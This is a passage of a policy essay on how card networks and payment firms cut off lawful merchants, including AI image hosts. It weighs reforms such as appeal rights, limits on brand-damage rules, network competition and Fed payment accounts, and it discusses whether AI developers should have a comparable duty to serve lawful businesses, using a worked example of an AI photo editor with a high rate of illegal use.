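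An appeal helps only if it reaches the company that made the decision. If Stripe drops a host because Mastercard objected, Stripe can check whether it identified the right account, but it cannot reinterpret Mastercard's rule, and the host has no right to appeal to Mastercard. A useful reform would require each company in the chain to pass the reasons down to the customer and the appeal back up to the company that made the decision. This would provide much of the "proportionate, informed, and transparent enforcement" that the International Game Developers Association asked for after itch.io hid its adult games. It would also be far less of a burden than a duty to serve, because the card network could still refuse after hearing the appeal.

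#### Brand-damage rules and liability

If card networks had no brand-damage rules, Mastercard could still bar fraud and illegal sales, but not sales of a lawful comic it found embarrassing. Removing these rules would have helped Steam more than Civitai. Valve says processors specifically cited Mastercard's brand-damage rule, Rule 5.12.7, when they objected to games on Steam. Most of those games depicted nobody real, whereas Civitai had a documented problem with non-consensual images of real people.

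If card networks had to serve every lawful business, Mastercard would have to let merchants sell AI-made intimate images in any country that had not yet passed a law on them. A narrower reform would let networks bar sexual depictions of real people who have not consented, but require them to follow the law on depictions of invented adults. The Fair Access to Banking Act comes closest to this reform because it would stop networks from using reputation as a reason to refuse service, but its fines are too small to give Mastercard much reason to change.

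A law could also provide that a payment company is not liable merely because it handled a lawful sale for a merchant that also had criminal users. This would reduce the company's exposure to lawsuits like the one against Visa, but the company would still owe any penalty in its contract with the network. An acquirer facing a $200,000 charge might therefore still refuse the host, so this protection would work best alongside limits on brand-damage rules.

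The protection could shield a company that knew about abuse and kept taking the money, so it should end once the company has specific evidence of illegal sales and fails to act. The Fair Access to Banking Act includes no such protection. The nearest precedent, a bill to make it easier for cannabis businesses to use banks, has passed the House seven times but never advanced in the Senate, according to Law360's *Congress Members Reintroduce Cannabis Banking Bill Again*. Sellers of AI pornography have less support in Congress than the cannabis industry, so a bill that helps them is unlikely to pass any faster.

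#### Competition between networks

The Credit Card Competition Act would directly address concentration in the credit card market. The Federal Reserve would have to stop networks and card issuers with more than $100 billion in assets from tying a credit card to a single network or to affiliated networks, according to Orrick's *Senators reintroduce bipartisan bill to increase competition in credit card market* (2026). Some cards from companies that run the whole payment system themselves would be exempt. The bill is meant to lower merchants' fees.

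If a customer's Visa card also worked on a smaller network, a host that Visa had barred could take the payment through that network. But the smaller network would have to accept the host, and it might not. American Express refuses adult sites despite its small share of the market. The host would also still need an acquirer, and the arrangement wouldn't help its customers with European cards.

U.S. Congress' *Credit Card Competition Act of 2026* (2026) has more political support than the other remedies, but probably the least direct effect on content. It went to the Senate banking committee on 13 January, the day President Trump endorsed it. Three more senators signed on in August (PYMNTS, *Credit Card Competition Act Gains New Senate Support*, 2026), and in October the administration was still pressing Congress to pass it (PYMNTS, *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition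 Act*, 2026).

#### Access to central bank payment services

Most payment companies need a bank to settle their transfers because they have no account at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed in May a limited "payment account" that eligible institutions could use only to clear and settle payments. They could not borrow from the Fed or earn interest on their balances. Steptoe expects the proposal to help some financial technology firms and uninsured institutions, including firms that deal in stablecoins (*Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Payment Account Proposal*, 2026).

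An image host could not open such an account itself. It might benefit if a payment company with its own account offered it bank transfers, since no commercial bank could then object. But the payment company could still refuse the host, and card payments would still run through Visa and Mastercard.

The proposal doesn't widen the legal class of eligible institutions. In an order issued the day before the proposal, the president asked the Fed to study options for doing so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account* (2026). The Fed's 120-day deadline to report passed on 16 September with no published findings, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026). The Fed has meanwhile encouraged its regional banks to pause decisions on the applicants that face its strictest review. Paridon objects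 to the related trend of firms seeking limited bank charters to get a bank's advantages without all of its obligations. Her objection suggests a possible bargain in which payment companies accept a fair-access duty in return for direct access to the Fed.

### Who should decide about access to AI

The same reasoning helps divide decisions among legislators, AI developers and payment firms. For a chatbot that writes erotic fiction for adults, legislators should decide whether people may sell it, what age checks it needs and who pays if it harms someone. They can hear from novelists and victims, and voters can remove them. The developer should decide whether its own model will write the scenes, since it can test the model and is responsible for how it behaves. The payment firm has no special knowledge of fiction, but it has the chargeback records, so it should decide how much money to hold back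 for refunds.

A duty on card networks to serve every lawful business would not automatically imply the same duty for AI developers. A bookmaker that OpenAI refuses has more alternatives than a merchant barred by both Visa and Mastercard, because it can try Anthropic or Google, whose usage policies have no gambling clause, or run an open-weight model. A developer is also more closely involved in what its customers sell. If it had to serve a business that sells erotic fiction, its own model would write the fiction, whereas a card network would only process the payments.

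That difference mostly disappears when a developer excludes certain users rather than certain uses. Helping a gun maker with payroll does not require the developer to do any work on guns. If a bank should not refuse the gun maker a current account because of its trade, it is hard to see why an AI developer should refuse it a spreadsheet assistant. Anthropic already says it does not categorically exclude any industry, a voluntary version of the same principle. A law could make this commitment binding without forcing Anthropic to write anything it objects to.

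A fair-access duty is harder to apply to Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned companies, because it would require an individual assessment and Anthropic cannot see what a parent company does with a model's output. Governments can better judge that risk, and they can restrict exports when they find it serious. The case for letting a developer act before governments do is stronger here than for fiction, because a mistake could be dangerous and hard to reverse.

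The answer could also change if most shoppers came to rely on one assistant to find products, because a lawful shop that it left out would have few other ways to reach them. The first two premises of the case for a duty would then apply to the assistant's shopping results, though still not to the text its model writes. A duty on card networks would have a smaller effect, but sooner. OpenAI currently excludes some trades under a heading about payment-network restrictions, and it would need another reason to exclude any trade that the networks had to serve.

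### A lawful service with a high rate of unlawful use

Suppose an AI photo-editing service lets adults alter pictures however they like, in a country that allows such tools but bans sexual images of real people made without their consent. Customers make 10,000 edits a week, and an audit of a random sample finds that 30 percent are illegal. Film crews, artists and ordinary customers make the other 7,000.

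Under a duty to serve, an acquirer could not refuse all photo editors, but it could refuse this one, because 3,000 illegal images a week are evidence about this particular editor. An acquirer with discretion could also refuse it, but might prefer to set a condition and keep the fees. The two sides therefore disagree about this case less than one might expect.

Setting a condition for service could work much better than refusing it. Suppose the editor adds a filter that stops 95 percent of the illegal edits and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the lawful ones. Illegal edits fall from 3,000 to 150 a week, and lawful customers lose 140 edits instead of the 7,000 they would lose if the acquirer dropped the editor. Dropping it might also move some of the 3,000 illegal edits to another service, as research on displacement suggests. The result depends heavily on how well the filter works. If it caught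 only half of the illegal edits, 1,500 a week would remain, and the acquirer would have good reason to drop the editor.

The Fair Access to Banking Act would require a large bank to set a numerical limit in advance, and an obvious choice is a maximum rate of illegal use. With the better filter, about 2.1 percent of this editor's remaining output would be illegal, so the editor would fail a 1 percent limit. Grok would have passed that limit if the bank had counted only sexualised images of children. These made up 0.5 percent of the sample that campaigners examined, which corresponds to an estimated 23,000 images in 11 days.

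A rate alone therefore favours very large platforms and treats all illegal images as equally serious. A better standard would also take into account the number of victims, how quickly the service responds to reports and whether it uses available safeguards, and would give far more weight to images of children. These factors are harder to fit into the bill's "quantitative" test, which suits loan defaults better than abuse. But an acquirer could still write them down in advance and apply them equally to the small editor and to X.

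If the editor refused to install a working filter, the acquirer could drop it under either argument, because the decision would be based on how this merchant runs its business. A competitor that installed the filter could keep its account.
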